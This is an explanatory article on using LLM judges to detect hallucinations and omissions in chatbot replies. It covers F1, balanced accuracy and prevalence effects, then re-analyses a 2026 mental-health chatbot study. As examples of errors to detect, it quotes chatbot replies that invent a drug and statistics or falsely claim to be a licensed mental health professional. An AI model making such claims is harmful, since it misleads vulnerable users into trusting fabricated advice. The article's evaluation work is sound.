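# LLM judges as hallucination detectors for chatbots, and why their scores change between datasets

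## What an LLM judge is and how its scores are calculated

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots run on such models, and their replies sometimes contain invented or false content, called hallucination. A reply can also be accurate but leave out something the user badly needed, which is called an omission. Nobody can read every reply of a busy chatbot, so operators and researchers often show the replies to a second language model, called an LLM judge, and instruct it to look for errors. An LLM judge is also the usual baseline in research on hallucination detectors, the simple method that a new method has to beat.

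Reported scores for LLM judges vary widely between datasets. Much of this variation can come from how the scores are calculated, even when the judge stays the same, so the definitions and formulas need care.

### What counts as an error

Whether a reply counts as false depends on what it is compared with, and researchers do not all use the same reference. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that receives a passage saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and is asked for his address. The model answers that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might well count this as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who tests general knowledge would count it as correct.

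In the older usage, a hallucination is output that doesn't match a source document. If a chatbot summarises an article about a company that missed analysts' revenue forecasts and writes that the company beat them, that is a hallucination, even if the article is wrong. As models improved, researchers widened the term to include claims that conflict with world knowledge. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (Hussain, Malin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mental health: a user asks which medication doctors commonly prescribe for anxiety, and the chatbot names "Anxiolyze-500", adding that over 80% of psychiatrists recommend it. Neither the drug nor the statistic exists. A chatbot can also hallucinate by contradicting the conversation, for example if a user mentions a peanut allergy and the chatbot later gives her a recipe that assumes she has no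 allergies.

For dialogue, *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the dialogue history or the external knowledge supplied, from extrinsic ones, which can't be verified against either. Definitions differ on whether to count extrinsic hallucinations. Liu and colleagues would mark an uncheckable claim as unknown and leave it out of the count, while Hussain and colleagues include unverifiable information in the definition of hallucination in their judge prompt. A reply with one untraceable statistic and no other errors would therefore count as a hallucination only under the second rule.

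Some schemes go further and can count a reply as a hallucination even if nothing in it is false. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, sort hallucinations by whether they conflict with the user's input, the context or established fact. In one of their examples of an input conflict, a user asked how to make amphetamine and the chatbot described the drug instead. Another researcher could just as easily classify that reply as an omission or a sensible refusal.

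Judging omissions requires a different standard, because no fact determines what a reply should contain. Hussain and colleagues give a clear example in which a user describes thoughts of self-harm and asks what to do, and the chatbot suggests talking to a friend or family member but doesn't mention a crisis line, emergency services or professional help. But their prompt also counts missing counterpoints and alternative perspectives as omissions, and by that measure most short replies omit something. Two careful annotators can disagree about an omission even if both have understood the reply correctly.

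### Where LLM judges came from

Researchers had tried using LLMs as judges in scattered studies before Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested the method systematically in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, calling it "LLM-as-a-judge". Open-ended chatbot answers have no answer key, and human ratings are slow and expensive. They therefore asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, which of two answers was better, and compared its verdicts with those of people. GPT-4 agreed with the human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with one another.

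That result is a large part of why the method is popular. A judge is also an obvious baseline because it needs no training data, can be built in an afternoon by writing a prompt, and gives reasons with its verdict. The 80% figure, however, concerns preferences between answers, not how many false statements a judge would find in a single answer. In the same study, GPT-4 judged pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, with each pair shown in both orders, and accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 trials. In at least one case, it could solve the problem when asked separately but was misled by the wrong answer it was shown.

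### The choices in a judge set-up

The term "LLM judge" covers many possible baselines, which differ first in what information the judge is given. A judge given only the question and the reply has to check facts against what it retained from training, and it cannot detect a contradiction with an earlier message. A source document or a reference answer makes the task easier. In the mathematics trials of Zheng and colleagues, failures fell from 14 to 6 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and to 3 when it supplied a reference solution.

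Giving a judge more material does not always help. Ren and colleagues tested six judges on replies in isolation, then again with the earlier exchange included for the second reply of each dialogue. With the exchange included, F1, a combined score explained below, rose slightly for one judge and fell for the other five. Their data was a weak test of whether the history helps, since only 9 of the 251 hallucinations were conflicts with context.

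The prompt then has to define the error, and the definition should match the one the human annotators used. If annotators accept unverifiable claims but the prompt defines them as errors, the judge's flags on those claims will count as false alarms even though it followed the prompt.

The judge's answer can be yes or no, or a number. Hussain and colleagues ask for severity ratings from 1 to 10. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) has the judge break a reply into separate claims and uses the share that are unsupported as the score. To turn a score into a flag, researchers set a threshold and flag every reply that scores at or above it. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so recall and false alarms each rise or stay the same. Researchers have to choose the threshold using data separate from the test data, or the results will overstate the judge's performance.

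A finer scale doesn't help if the scores fail to separate good replies from bad. Cherif tested only small models, of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, and the judge's scores were nearly the same for all replies. The scores ran slightly in the wrong direction, and even after Cherif reversed them, a randomly chosen hallucinated reply outscored a randomly chosen correct one only 51% of the time. That is barely better than chance, so no choice of threshold would make this judge useful.

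Researchers can also put worked examples in the prompt. When Zheng and colleagues added three, GPT-4 kept the same verdict 77.5% of the time after they swapped the order of the answers, up from 65.0%. The longer prompt made each call four times as expensive, and they cautioned that more consistent verdicts are not necessarily more accurate.

Finally, several judges can vote, which can improve accuracy if their mistakes are independent. Suppose three judges each catch 70% of errors and wrongly flag 20% of clean replies. With independent mistakes, a majority vote catches 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or about 78% of errors, and wrongly flags only about 10% of clean replies. If all three make mistakes on the same replies, voting gives the same result as using one judge. Ren and colleagues tried three combinations of judges, and none had a higher F1 than the best single judge, which they attributed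 to correlated errors among the judges.

### From flags to scores

To score a judge, researchers collect replies that people have labelled and count how flags and labels coincide. The counts go into a confusion matrix:

| | Judge flags the reply | Judge passes the reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Label: error** | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| **Label: no error** | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

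All the common scores are ratios of these four counts.

| Score | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (sensitivity) | TP / (TP + FN) | share of labelled errors that the judge flags |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | share of flags that are labelled errors |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | share of error-free replies that the judge flags |
| Specificity | 1 − false-positive rate | share of error-free replies that the judge passes |
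| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | harmonic mean of precision and recall |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + specificity) / 2 | average success on the two kinds of reply |

F1 also equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). Because a harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs, a judge with high recall but very low precision still gets a low F1. The formula doesn't include true negatives. Accuracy, (TP + TN) divided by all replies, does include them, but it can be misleading when errors are rare. If 2% of replies contain errors, a detector that never flags anything is 98% accurate.

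Prevalence is the share of replies whose label is "error". Recall uses only the top row of the matrix, and the false-positive rate uses only the bottom row. Precision uses both rows, so it depends on how many replies are in each.

### One judge at three error rates

This example runs the same judge, with a recall of 0.70 and a false-positive rate of 0.20, on 1,000 replies at each of three hallucination prevalences.

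| | 50% errors | 25% errors | 2% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 350 | 175 | 14 |
| False negatives | 150 | 75 | 6 |
| False positives | 100 | 150 | 196 |
| True negatives | 400 | 600 | 784 |
| Precision | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| **F1** | **0.74** | **0.61** | **0.12** |
| F1 of flagging everything | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

At 2%, the judge wrongly flags a fifth of 980 clean replies, and those 196 false alarms swamp the 14 errors it finds. Anyone who saw only the F1 row would conclude that the judge had collapsed. With prevalence p, recall r and false-positive rate f, the general formula is

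F1 = 2pr / [p(1 + r) + (1 − p)f].

Researchers often test on a balanced sample, resampled so that half the items contain the error. Random resampling within each class raises precision and F1 but doesn't change recall or the false-positive rate, except by chance, so an F1 from a balanced sample isn't comparable with one from data at the natural rate. If a paper gives precision P, recall r and prevalence p, a reader can partly correct for this by calculating the false-positive rate as f = rp(1 − P) / [P(1 − p)], and then precision or F1 at any other prevalence.

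The second-last row of the table shows the always-flag rule, which flags every reply. Its recall is 1 because it misses no errors, and its precision is p, the share of all replies that contain errors. Its F1 is therefore 2p / (1 + p), which is 0.67 when p is 50% and 0.04 when p is 2%. On a balanced sample, a detector can score 0.67 without any ability to tell replies with errors from those without.

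Comparing the two formulas shows that a judge has a higher F1 than the always-flag rule only when prevalence is below (r − f) / (1 − f). For the judge in the example, that threshold is 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. On a dataset with a higher prevalence of errors, flagging every reply gives a higher F1 than using the judge, even though the judge can tell good replies from bad.

The small models in Cherif's benchmark hallucinated on 93% of one set of questions, 74% of another and 2.5% of a third. Cherif set detection thresholds on either of the two high-rate sets and averaged the resulting F1 over six detection methods, one of them an LLM judge. The averages were 0.85, 0.82 and 0.06, in the same order. Flagging every answer would score 0.96, 0.85 and 0.05, so the detectors did worse than that on the first two sets and only slightly better on the third. This is odd, because a threshold tuned for F1 can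 be set low enough to flag everything. The F1 scores closely follow the hallucination rates and give very little evidence of detection skill.

### The case for balanced accuracy

Balanced accuracy stays at 0.75 across the table, and the always-flag rule scores 0.50 on it, the same as coin-flipping. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy*, a position paper written largely at Meta, that researchers should use this metric to choose their judges.

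Their argument starts from a particular use. A developer wants to know which of two chatbots misbehaves more often, and lets a judge do the counting. If a chatbot's true error rate is x, the judge flags a share

y = r·x + f·(1 − x),

the errors it catches plus the clean replies it wrongly flags. For two chatbots whose true rates differ by Δx, the measured rates differ by (r − f)·Δx. The judge shrinks every real difference by the factor r − f, a quantity that medical statisticians know as Youden's J. With the judge from the example, J is 0.5. Chatbots with true error rates of 10% and 20% come out at 25% and 30%: both figures are badly off, though knowing r and f would allow a correction, and the gap is half its real size. A judge with a larger J preserves more of the gap. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1) / 2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J, on a more familiar scale.

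Collot and colleagues support this with 100,000 simulated contests, each with three judges and five chatbots. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy ranked the chatbots best in 75% of contests, and the judge with the highest F1 did so in 62%. The algebra is sound, but the simulation probably overstates the practical gain. It draws each judge's recall and false-positive rate at random between 0 and 1, so half of the judges are worse than chance, and F1 is most misleading for a judge that flags nearly everything. Researchers choosing between two reasonable prompts are less likely to face such extreme cases.

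### Whether recall depends on prevalence

In their introduction, Collot and colleagues list recall with precision and F1 among the scores that change with the class distribution, but they later correctly call it prevalence-independent. Recall is TP / (TP + FN), and both counts come only from replies that contain errors, so adding ten thousand clean replies to the test set changes neither. If recall depended on prevalence by definition, balanced accuracy would too, since it is the average of recall and specificity.

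Measured recall can still differ between datasets with different error rates, mainly because the errors themselves may be of different kinds. Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* gives the textbook position that sensitivity and specificity are stable for practical purposes, and adds in parentheses that study design and population can shift them. In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) think clinicians and policymakers too often overlook that qualification. Tests go wrong mostly on borderline cases, so a study with few of them makes the test look more accurate. They give the example of a pregnancy test evaluated at an antenatal clinic, where most women are either definitely pregnant or very probably not.

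They also give a hypothetical example. In a study that compares hospital patients known to have an infection with people from an orthopaedic clinic, a test has a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. In a study of the general population, the same test has a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If 10% of a doctor's patients have the infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection using the first study's figures and a 50% chance using the second's. Adjusting for prevalence is not enough, because the test's error rates also differ between the two studies.

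A medical test's sensitivity and specificity can vary with how common the disease is, though the direction of the change is less settled. In *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues (2013) found that prevalence was significantly associated with sensitivity or specificity in 8 meta-analyses, 35% of those they examined. Specificity tended to be lower where disease was more common, and sensitivity showed no systematic trend. In a larger sample, Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) found higher sensitivity and lower specificity at higher prevalence. The analogy suggests caution about testing LLM judges on datasets full of blatant errors. A judge may always catch a made-up drug name like "Anxiolyze-500" but miss a slightly wrong dosage, so its recall on a dataset depends on how many errors of each kind the dataset contains.

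Recall can also change when researchers choose a new threshold for each dataset to maximise F1. The judge is then no longer fixed, and the best threshold for F1 shifts with the prevalence of errors. When errors are rare, measured recall also varies by chance because there are few cases to measure it on. With 20 errors in the test set, a judge whose true recall is 0.70 will quite often show 0.60 or 0.80.

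### What balanced accuracy hides

Balanced accuracy gives recall and specificity equal weight, regardless of how many replies each is calculated from. When 2% of 1,000 replies contain errors, one percentage point of recall represents a fifth of a reply and one percentage point of specificity represents almost ten replies, but both change balanced accuracy by the same amount.

In an example from Collot and colleagues' paper, two judges assess 1,000 replies, of which 8.3% are violations. The first judge has recall of 0.76 and specificity of 0.85; the second has 0.57 and 0.92. The first has higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 to 0.75, and they call it the correct choice. That is true for comparing chatbots, but the first judge's precision is 0.32, so about two of every three flags are false alarms. Someone who has to read the flags might reasonably prefer the second. Collot and colleagues acknowledge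 in their limitations that a judge with higher balanced accuracy can have lower precision, and they recommend looking at the confusion matrix as well.

Balanced accuracy is less informative when errors are rarer. The judge in the worked example has a balanced accuracy of 0.75, but so does a judge with recall 0.55 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, and so does one with recall 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.45. On 1,000 replies with 20 errors, the three judges catch 14, 11 and 19 errors and raise 196, 49 and 441 false alarms, respectively. A clinic with staff to read at most 100 flagged replies per 1,000 could use only the judge with recall 0.55, which would miss 9 of the 20 errors.

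## A mental health chatbot study: one judge, two datasets

In April 2026, Hussain and colleagues published a study that tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as a judge on two sets of mental health conversations. It caught 9.3% of the labelled hallucinations in one dataset and 1.6% in the other. The researchers call this "severe brittleness" and attribute it to a lack of domain-specific guidance rather than the model's size.

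GPT-4o-mini missed nearly all the hallucinations in both datasets. The rest of the comparison is harder to interpret because the share of errors in the samples behind the published scores ranges from about 4% to 51%. Hussain and colleagues do not report those shares next to the scores, but readers can work them out with some algebra.

### The two datasets

Hussain and colleagues built the first dataset, which they call the custom dataset. Its hallucination task has 4,418 chatbot replies, of which 87 (1.97%) contain a hallucination, and its omission task has 3,368 replies, of which 124 (3.68%) contain an omission. The annotators were mental health clinicians, healthcare administrators, patients with a diagnosis, and caregivers. Three people from different groups assessed each reply and had to agree unanimously, and a senior "meta-expert" settled disagreements. It isn't clear how those two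 rules worked together. If the expert's decision was enough, some labels were not unanimous. If the researchers excluded replies with split votes, the dataset lacks many of the hard cases.

The dataset probably grew out of V-CARES, a project to rate healthcare chatbots that two of the five authors, Susannah Rose and Zhijun Yin, run at Vanderbilt. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Rating the Chatbots for Reliability in Health Care* (2025) describes plans for a first study on depression and anxiety, with feedback from about 400 patients and from clinicians and community members. Hussain and colleagues don't name the project, so this is a guess based on its similar aims and participants.

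They write that the low error rates reflect reality, but a related study with four of the same authors found much higher ones. In *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions*, Ni, Qadir and colleagues (2026) had three annotators label 2,075 replies from Meta's Llama 3.3, again with experts to resolve disagreements, and found hallucinations in 6.5% and omissions in 13.2%. Their prompts were a stress test with many distressed users, so we would expect more errors, but the labelling rule may also explain some of the difference.

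In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) show that counting only the errors all annotators agree on can miss many others. They had at least two people check each of 1,741 short sections of chatbot answers to medical questions. The annotators agreed on 1,339 sections and found errors in only six of those. Medical experts and fact-checkers then reviewed the disputed sections, along with others that a GPT-5 judge had flagged, and confirmed most of them as errors. The judge's F1 was 0.04 against the unanimous labels and 0.80 to 0.85 after the review. The higher scores are somewhat inflated because the judge's own flags helped determine which sections were reviewed.

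Most of that change was in precision. The judge had caught five of the six unanimous errors, but its precision was only 2%, largely because the annotators had missed errors that it flagged. If the custom dataset has the same problem, its labels understate the judges' precision. Missing labels would not explain why GPT-4o-mini missed nine in ten of the hallucinations that people did label.

The second dataset consists of 994 conversations from Kaggle, a website for sharing datasets. It has 243 labelled hallucinations (24%) and 511 labelled omissions (51%), which is 12 and 14 times the rates in the custom dataset. Hussain and colleagues do not say who assigned these labels or what rule they followed. They also write that they know of no public dataset for detecting hallucinations or omissions in mental health, which suggests that the Kaggle conversations came without labels. (At least one such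 dataset does exist. Yarmohammadi, DeLucia and colleagues (2026), in *MedExpert*, present 540 question–reply pairs on young adult mental health and prenatal care, which clinicians annotated for accuracy and completeness.)

The closest match by name is Kaggle's *NLP Mental Health Conversations*, which has columns for the user's message and the reply but no error labels. According to its description, psychologists wrote the replies. It is unconfirmed whether Hussain and colleagues used this dataset. If they did, the judge was checking answers written by people for chatbot hallucinations, and a sentence such as "I have seen this in my practice" could well be true. The recall of 1.6% should not be treated as a measure of the judge's ability until the source of the labels is known.

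### The judge prompt and its scale

The judge sees the user's message and the chatbot's reply, but no medical source or reference answer. A single prompt covers both hallucinations and omissions, with six descriptions of each and a checklist of things to consider for each. The judge then rates the reply from 1 to 10 on both problems.

| Score | Hallucination scale | Omission scale |
|---|---|---|
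| 1 | none, perfectly factual | none, fully comprehensive |
| 2–3 | mostly accurate, minor unverifiable details | covers most key points |
| 4–5 | some unfounded assertions | leaves out important aspects |
| 6–7 | several unfounded claims | misses several key components |
| 8–10 | mostly fabricated | fundamentally incomplete |

The prompt doesn't mention mental health, crisis lines, medication or therapy, or tell the judge what to do if a chatbot claims to be a person. It also puts the two scores before the explanations and specific errors. A model that follows this order without reasoning beforehand gives its scores before it has written down any errors. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 graded mathematics answers more reliably when it reasoned step by step.

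Hussain and colleagues tried thresholds from 2 to 9 for turning the scores into flags. They kept 2, the lowest, because it gave the highest F1.

In one of the study's examples, a user asked about transcranial magnetic stimulation, a treatment for depression, and the chatbot's answer began, "As a licensed mental health professional, I'd be happy to share some information". This false claim is a serious error because it could lead the user to trust the advice more than they should. The judge still gave the reply a hallucination score of 2 and called it "mostly accurate". Another reply, in which the chatbot claimed to have worked with many people who had similar feelings, also got a 2.

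These scores follow the scale quite closely, even though they look wrong. The scale measures how much of a reply is fabricated, so an accurate explanation that starts with one false sentence should score near the bottom, however harmful that sentence is. The human label is yes or no, so an annotator who notices the false claim marks the whole reply as a hallucination. Even a judge that notices every false sentence can therefore disagree with the labels, unless the threshold is low enough to count a score of 2 as a hallucination.

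It is unclear whether a score of 2, the chosen threshold, counted as a hallucination. Researchers usually flag replies that score at or above the threshold, which would mean the judge caught both of these replies. But Hussain and colleagues present them as cases where it underestimated the problem, which would make more sense if only scores above 2 counted. If a score of 2 did count, GPT-4o-mini rated more than 90% of the labelled hallucinations in the custom dataset as perfectly factual. If it didn't, an unknown number of them scored 2, and a threshold one point lower would have caught those.

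### The published scores

Hussain and colleagues' main results table includes three OpenAI models as judges. GPT-4o-mini judged both datasets, while GPT-5 and the reasoning model o3 judged only the custom dataset. Newer models have since replaced all three.

| Task | Judge | Dataset | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | GPT-4o-mini | Custom | 0.546 | 1.000 | 0.093 | 0.17 |
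| Hallucination | GPT-4o-mini | Kaggle | 0.759 | 0.800 | 0.016 | 0.03 |
| Hallucination | GPT-5 | Custom | 0.936 | 0.146 | 0.154 | 0.15 |
| Hallucination | o3 | Custom | 0.943 | 0.107 | 0.076 | 0.09 |
| Omission | GPT-4o-mini | Custom | 0.547 | 0.538 | 0.667 | 0.60 |
| Omission | GPT-4o-mini | Kaggle | 0.652 | 0.746 | 0.489 | 0.59 |
| Omission | GPT-5 | Custom | 0.533 | 0.241 | 0.718 | 0.36 |
| Omission | o3 | Custom | 0.354 | 0.202 | 0.856 | 0.33 |

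On hallucinations in the custom dataset, GPT-4o-mini has perfect precision and 55% accuracy, while GPT-5 has 15% precision and 94% accuracy. If both had judged the same replies, GPT-5's higher recall could not have offset so many more false alarms and raised its accuracy 39 points above GPT-4o-mini's. The samples must therefore have contained different shares of errors.

### Recovering the share of errors

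Suppose a share p of the replies contain an error, and the judge has recall r and precision P. It misses p(1 − r) of all replies. Its correct flags make up pr, and for every correct flag there are (1 − P) / P false ones, so its false alarms make up pr(1 − P) / P. These are the only two ways to be wrong, so together they equal 1 minus the accuracy A:

1 − A = p(1 − r) + pr(1 − P) / P.

Solving for the prevalence gives

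p = (1 − A) / [1 − r + r(1 − P) / P].

For GPT-5 on hallucinations, p is 0.064 / (0.846 + 0.154 × 0.854 / 0.146), or 3.7%. The formulas in the previous section then give the false-positive rate and balanced accuracy. All the figures in the next table are calculated from the paper's published scores and do not appear in the paper.

| Task | Judge | Dataset | Prevalence | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy | F1 of flagging everything |
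|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | GPT-4o-mini | Custom | 50% | 0% | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Hallucination | GPT-4o-mini | Kaggle | 24% | 0.1% | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Hallucination | GPT-5 | Custom | 3.7% | 3.4% | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Hallucination | o3 | Custom | 3.7% | 2.4% | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Omission | GPT-4o-mini | Custom | 50% | 57% | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Omission | GPT-4o-mini | Kaggle | 51% | 18% | 0.66 | 0.68 |
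| Omission | GPT-5 | Custom | 18% | 51% | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Omission | o3 | Custom | 18% | 76% | 0.55 | 0.31 |

The results are approximate because the published scores are rounded and may be averages over five subsets of the data. For the Kaggle rows, though, the formula gives 24% and 51%, which match 243/994 and 511/994. For GPT-4o-mini's two custom rows, it gives 50%, which fits the paper's statement that all experiments used balanced sampling.

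That statement can't be true of GPT-5 and o3. Their hallucination rows have a prevalence of 3.7%, nearly twice the 1.97% in the full custom dataset. This matches the dataset's omission rate of 3.68%, which may be a coincidence or a mix-up. Their omission rows have a prevalence of about 18%, which matches neither a balanced sample nor the full dataset. The same results table includes SAC3, a method that looks for inconsistencies between a model's answers. Hussain and colleagues report that it flagged no hallucinations in the custom dataset and had an accuracy of 90%. A detector that never flags anything is wrong only on replies that contain hallucinations, so those replies must have made up 10% of that sample.

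The custom dataset thus appears in the results with at least three different hallucination rates, so comparing F1 down the column is misleading. For omissions, GPT-4o-mini has an F1 of 0.60 and GPT-5 has 0.36. Given the false-positive rates in the table, GPT-5's F1 on a balanced sample would be about 0.64 and o3's about 0.65, both higher than GPT-4o-mini's. For hallucinations, GPT-5 would rise from 0.15 to 0.26 and move from second place to first. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) warns that two classifiers can swap places on F1 when only the class ratio changes, and that a researcher could exploit this by picking a ratio that favours her own method.

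Some independent evidence supports the correction. In an appendix, Hussain and colleagues report that GPT-5, prompted without examples, had an F1 of 0.678 on a balanced sample of 248 replies from the omission set. This is close to the 0.64 predicted here and nearly double the 0.36 in the main table, but only slightly above the 0.667 that a detector would get by flagging every reply.

### Hallucinations: 8 of 87 and 4 of 243

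The balanced hallucination sample had 174 replies, 87 with hallucinations and 87 without. With 9.3% recall and perfect precision, GPT-4o-mini caught about 8 of the 87 and raised no false alarms. On the Kaggle data, it flagged only about 5 of 994 replies, 4 of them correctly. Its accuracy there was 75.9%, compared with 75.6% if it had flagged nothing.

The difference in prevalence hardly affects these two F1 scores. A judge with no false alarms and recall r has an F1 of 2r / (1 + r) at any prevalence, and GPT-4o-mini comes close to that on both datasets. The drop in F1 from 0.17 to 0.03 therefore reflects a drop in measured recall. This drop is more than sampling noise, because the 95% confidence intervals for recall, roughly 5% to 17% on the custom dataset and 0.6% to 4% on Kaggle, do not overlap.

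It is less certain that the datasets caused the drop. In the same appendix, Hussain and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini had an F1 of only 0.043 on the balanced hallucination sample of 174 replies, again without examples in the prompt. This means it caught two or three of the 87 hallucinations, or about 2% to 3%. That is about as bad as the result on Kaggle, but these replies came from the custom dataset. The prompt or threshold may have been different in that experiment. But if recall on the custom dataset can fall from 9% to 2% between runs, the gap between the datasets might have little to do with their conversations.

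The perfect precision also rests on very little data. The balanced sample keeps only 87 of the 4,331 clean replies, so finding no false alarms in it is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 4%. At that rate, false alarms would outnumber correct flags in data with the natural error rate. Collot and colleagues object to this kind of downsampling because it wastes expensive labels. Here it discarded 4,244 labels that would have given a far better estimate of the false-positive rate.

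On the custom dataset, GPT-5 and o3 were not clearly better. Their recall on hallucinations was 15.4% and 7.6%, and their accuracy of about 94% was slightly below the 96% they would have reached by flagging nothing. In the main table, all three judges missed at least five in six of the labelled hallucinations. This is the firmest result in the study because adjusting for prevalence does not change it.

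### Omissions: the same F1 from different behaviour

GPT-4o-mini judged omissions very differently on the two datasets, even though its F1 scores were nearly the same, at 0.60 on the custom dataset and 0.59 on Kaggle. The scores are comparable here because omission prevalence is about half in both samples.

On the custom dataset, GPT-4o-mini caught 67% of the omissions but also flagged 57% of the replies without one. That is close to guessing, because it flagged 62% of all replies, and flagging that many at random would catch 62% of the omissions. On Kaggle it caught 49% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 18% of the complete replies. Its recall was 18 points lower there, but it was better at telling complete replies from incomplete ones, with a balanced accuracy of 0.66 compared with 0.55. Recall alone would therefore be misleading, and F1 shows no difference between the datasets. On both,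 flagging every reply would give a higher F1 than the judge's.

Part of the difference may come from what the replies left out. Ni and colleagues found omissions in 36% of replies about crisis and suicidality but in fewer than 4% of replies about other illnesses that occur alongside depression or anxiety. A missing crisis hotline is probably easier to notice than a missing caveat about a second diagnosis, so a dataset's mix of topics could change a judge's recall even if the annotators applied the same standard. Hussain and colleagues don't break down the judge's results by topic.

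The recall figures may also overstate the judges' performance, because an incomplete reply counts as detected even if the judge flags it for the wrong reason. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the explanations of LLM judges with those of clinicians on two sets of medical chatbot replies. When both marked a reply incomplete, their explanations fully agreed on what was missing in only 24.6% of cases and named entirely different gaps in 30.2%. In one example, a pregnant user asked about lifting weights. The clinician wanted a warning about weights that could drop on her abdomen, but the judge's explanation listed advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as preeclampsia. The researchers used another LLM to match the explanations, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, an operator who used the judge's explanations to repair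 replies would often add something other than what the clinician thought was missing.

### Where the text and the tables disagree

In the study's text, o3 has 100% recall, 18.6% precision and an F1 of 0.314 on omissions, but in the results table it has 85.6% recall and 20.2% precision.

The figures in the text are what the always-flag rule would score on a sample where 18.6% of replies have omissions, including the F1 of 2 × 0.186 / 1.186, or 0.314. The prevalence calculated from the table is 18.3%, which suggests that both results come from similar samples. The text may describe an earlier run or another threshold. Either way, the perfect recall is no evidence that o3 can recognise an omission. The results in the table are only a little better, with o3 flagging 86% of the replies with omissions and 76% of those without.

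Choosing the threshold that gives the best F1 encourages this. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves that if a classifier gives every item the same score, flagging everything maximises expected F1. A weak judge's scores are slightly more informative than that, but searching for the best F1 still pushes its threshold towards flagging everything. The omission scale makes this easy. Only a "fully comprehensive" reply gets a 1, and the prompt counts missing counterpoints as omissions, so a strict judge could give nearly every short reply at least a 2. On the hallucination scale, by contrast, GPT-4o-mini gave such low scores that even the lowest threshold in the search caught almost nothing. A threshold of 1 would have flagged every reply and raised F1 on the balanced sample from 0.17 to 0.67 without improving detection.

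Other figures also differ between parts of the paper. The accuracy of leading LLM judges is 52% in the abstract and 54% in the introduction, while the judges' accuracy in the results table ranges from 35% to 94%. GPT-4o-mini's F1 on the Kaggle hallucinations is 0.03 in the table and 0.040 in the appendix. Hussain and colleagues also write that the judges' F1 on hallucinations varied eightfold across datasets, from 0.04 to 0.33. No judge in the table has an F1 near 0.33 on hallucinations, but o3 does on omissions, so the range seems to mix two tasks and two models. The appendix gives a ratio of 4.2, which at least compares the same judge on the same task.

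These inconsistencies make the study poor evidence for the size of any change between datasets, but they don't overturn its finding of low recall on hallucinations.

### Whether missing guidance explains the results

Hussain and colleagues argue that a judge asked for a direct verdict has to work out for itself what counts as a hallucination in therapy, which takes clinical training it doesn't have. The prompt did leave out a lot of guidance, but GPT-4o-mini received the same prompt for both datasets, so the missing guidance alone can't explain why recall was higher on one of them. It could help explain the gap if the Kaggle conversations required more clinical knowledge, but the paper contains no evidence on whether they did. Differences in the labels would explain the gap just as well.

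The evidence on model size is mixed. GPT-5 and o3 did not clearly beat GPT-4o-mini on hallucinations in the custom dataset, which counts against the idea that a stronger model solves the problem, but GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o-mini on the Kaggle data. The appendix gives GPT-5's scores on balanced samples from KMHC, which appears to be the Kaggle data because the sample sizes match (the 486 replies for hallucinations are twice 243). Without examples in the prompt, GPT-5's F1 on these hallucinations was 0.23, close to the 0.26 calculated above for a balanced sample of the custom dataset. GPT-4o-mini's F1 was 0.03, which would barely change on a balanced sample. On omissions, GPT-5 scored 0.61 on the Kaggle data and 0.68 on the custom dataset. A model can behave differently on two datasets and still get similar F1 scores, as GPT-4o-mini did on omissions, but the only large drop in F1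 between datasets was for GPT-4o-mini, the smallest of the three models.

Hussain and colleagues also found that replies with higher error scores from the judge tended to get lower scores for relevance (r = −0.565) and professionalism (r = −0.542), and they infer that judges mistake cautious professional language for error. The correlations don't support this. A high error score means a bad reply and a high relevance score means a good one, so a judge that worked perfectly would probably show a negative correlation too. If the judge scored careful wording as error, it should also raise false alarms, but GPT-4o-mini raised no false alarms about hallucinations in the balanced sample and about one in the whole Kaggle dataset.

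A better test is to give judges more guidance and see what changes. DeLucia and colleagues did this for omissions in the MedExpert replies on mental health and prenatal care. They tried a plain three-point scale, a five-point rubric based on potential harm to the patient, and a checklist tailored to each question. They also tested versions of the first two with an instruction to look for missing information and red flags, a four-step reasoning procedure, and several examples annotated by clinicians. One of the three models, OpenBioLLM, had extra training on biomedical text.

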